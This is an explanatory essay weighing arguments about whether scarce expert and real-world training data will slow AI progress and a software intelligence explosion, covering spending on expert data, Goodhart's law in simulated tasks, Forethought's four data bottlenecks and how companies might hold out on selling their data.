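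Von Werra also sees "no notable signs of generalization" to new tasks. That seems too strong, because Zeng and colleagues' models improved on puzzles they hadn't trained on. OpenAI also says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, so the proof can't have been in its training data, though many of the methods may have been. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. That result came before Astra, but it fits Patel's view that learning itself has improved less than the benchmarks suggest.

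### Spending on expert data

Developers' spending gives some idea of how much they value this data. Forethought cites reports that Mercor, a marketplace for credentialed experts, had gross revenue of roughly $2 billion a year by mid-2026, and that Surge AI, another data company, had around $1 billion. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples for its Project Mercury. Patel expects the whole industry's revenue to reach tens of billions of dollars soon.

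Forethought warns that vendors' revenue overstates how much expert work goes into leading models, because it includes the vendors' own margins, work by non-experts and sales to other customers. The revenue also leaves out environments that developers build themselves. At $150 an hour, $2 billion would buy at most 13 million hours, or about 6,700 years of full-time work. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the cost of building one large training site at $22–28 billion. Expert data is therefore a substantial business but a modest expense compared with the computers used for training. The data may still contribute a lot, since a few good examples may make a great deal of computation useful.

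### Work that leaves no record

Reed doubts that developers can obtain the data for most real work so easily. He is arguing against the idea that AI systems which automate AI research would soon become better than people at everything. He says these systems would need practice to become good at other work, and that for most tasks there is no record of someone doing the work. For example, there are many books about negotiation but few step-by-step records of negotiations with their outcomes. He argues that a more efficient learner wouldn't help if there is no relevant data.

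Reed considers programming an exception because the internet supplied so much data for training models to code. If the internet had never existed, he guesses, people would have to spend tens of billions of hours producing that data. At Project Mercury's rate of $150 an hour, even ten billion hours would cost $1.5 trillion. He thinks most occupations lack comparable data today.

He also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because an AI system that has never done a job can't tell whether its simulation of that job rewards the right things. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the SWE-bench benchmark. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Systems that used such measures to improve themselves in an isolated data centre would only appear to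 be approaching superintelligence.

His more speculative argument borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers reveal what they want through what they buy, so some of the necessary information doesn't exist until somebody offers them a product. As with the sealed envelope, more computation can't replace observation. But past purchases are still good evidence of future ones. A simulation could give a model useful practice at running a shop, though the model might still have to learn local tastes from real customers.

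Reed's claim that the data doesn't exist is also partly out of date in fields where developers pay people to create it, as OpenAI did for financial models. He accepts that developers can get more by letting AI systems act in the world, or even by building factories and putting cameras on the workers, but objects that this will be slow and expensive. A reader replied that some industries, perhaps including online software, might provide enough data cheaply, and that models sometimes generalise suddenly after long training. That could happen, but the reader acknowledged that nobody knows how much data it would take.

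### Forethought's four bottlenecks

Forethought agrees that data is a constraint but expects it to matter less once AI systems do most AI research. Its essay is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the supply of computation stays roughly constant. In Forethought's account, this begins around when a company's AI systems alone could make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Together, they might then multiply research labour about tenfold, which by a rough calculation would triple the pace of software progress. Forethought considers four ways a shortage of data might interfere.

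The most obvious objection is that today's models would need millions of examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought replies that AI researchers would first find a learning method at least as efficient as a person's, and that a few months of recordings would then be enough for many jobs.

Another objection is that past progress relied on ever larger datasets. Forethought answers that better software needs less data and that researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. But the measured progress in software may come largely from better data. Some improvements also work well only in models trained with more computation and more data. Forethought says this could very plausibly prevent the explosion, but classifies it as a shortage of computation, which may understate the importance of data.

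The third bottleneck appears when models surpass human experts. Until then, developers can improve data by filtering human work or paying better experts. After that, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any that exist, by thinking for longer or setting tasks whose results they can check. Forethought expects this to slow every step without stopping acceleration. For example, if two successive steps that would have taken 4 months and 1 month each take 50 percent longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, so progress still speeds up.

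The example assumes that the handicap stays about the same. If the first step takes six months, the second would have to take six times as long as originally expected before acceleration stopped. A much smaller delay would stop it if the steps would otherwise have taken four months and three and a half. Checking answers could also become harder as the tasks become more advanced, which would increase the handicap.

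Forethought calls the last bottleneck a "paradigm tax". A model can work with the Transformer, the design behind most language models, partly because people have written so much about it in tutorials, discussions and code. If AI researchers invent a replacement, their successors will have little to learn from and may be worse at working with it. One write-up won't be enough for a model that needs many examples. Developers could generate a varied set of examples or improve how models learn, but either would take time and computation.

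Forethought would be surprised if shortages of data made the explosion take more than twice as long, but it is less confident about the period before the explosion. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, developers may have to build data for most parts of AI research, which might significantly delay automation and therefore the start of the explosion.

### Would a better learning method transfer?

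Most of Forethought's case for rapid automation across the economy depends on AI researchers discovering a much more efficient learning method. Human learning shows that such a method is possible, but Forethought says it is unclear how much language models' learning efficiency has improved so far. It suggests four approaches: better training from scratch, learning within a long working memory, synthetic data made from a few real examples, and entirely new methods. The second would probably require models to store internal "thoughts" that aren't words. Forethought expects some combination to succeed because AI systems could test so many ideas, but this research hasn't happened yet.

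Reed objects that researchers in an isolated data centre couldn't tell which learning method was best without testing the methods on real problems. Forethought distinguishes the trained model from the method that trained it. AlphaZero's method trained networks to play both chess and Go, though the chess network can't play Go. The Transformer was designed for language but also works for images, sound and robot control. Forethought proposes developing a method on programming and mathematics, then testing it on very different digital tasks, such as World of Warcraft, accounting software and old government computer systems, and on a few real-world tasks.

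This is a good answer to the claim that simulated tasks can't lead to a general method. But a general method would still need data about each new job, just as AlphaZero had to play a huge number of games of Go. Forethought also points out that human learning evolved for survival on the savanna, yet works for physics. But it evolved in the real world, where feedback is noisy and delayed, and a method tuned on tasks with quick, clear answers might not cope as well with those conditions. The proposed real-world tests would help show whether it can.

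A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that an accelerating explosion in AI progress might be impossible until AI systems learn about as efficiently as people. The reader's reasoning was that good research depends on judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, and researchers in a fast-changing field have to update that judgement from few examples. Forethought partly anticipates this objection in its essay. It expects that, until AI systems learn that efficiently, humans will keep doing the work for which little data exists, or AI systems will get by with constant checking and very long thinking. It is uncertain whether that would be enough, because finding a more efficient learning method itself requires research judgement.

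Even an efficient learner would need access to information that companies now guard. Forethought suggests that AI developers could pay the owner more than the information earns, or train a separate model that only the owner may use. It also gives an example in which a sale fails. Three sandwich companies earn $1 each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company can demand $4 of that because its data is now scarce, which leaves $1 for the other two to share. Each company would therefore rather be the one that holds out.

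In competitive industries, Forethought expects holdouts to give in once a rival adopts AI. It guesses that AI systems would learn to do most of the work within a year of the explosion. Reed expects companies with useful records to have much more bargaining power than they realise. He thinks AI developers may enter industries themselves, one at a time, and collect the data by doing the work.
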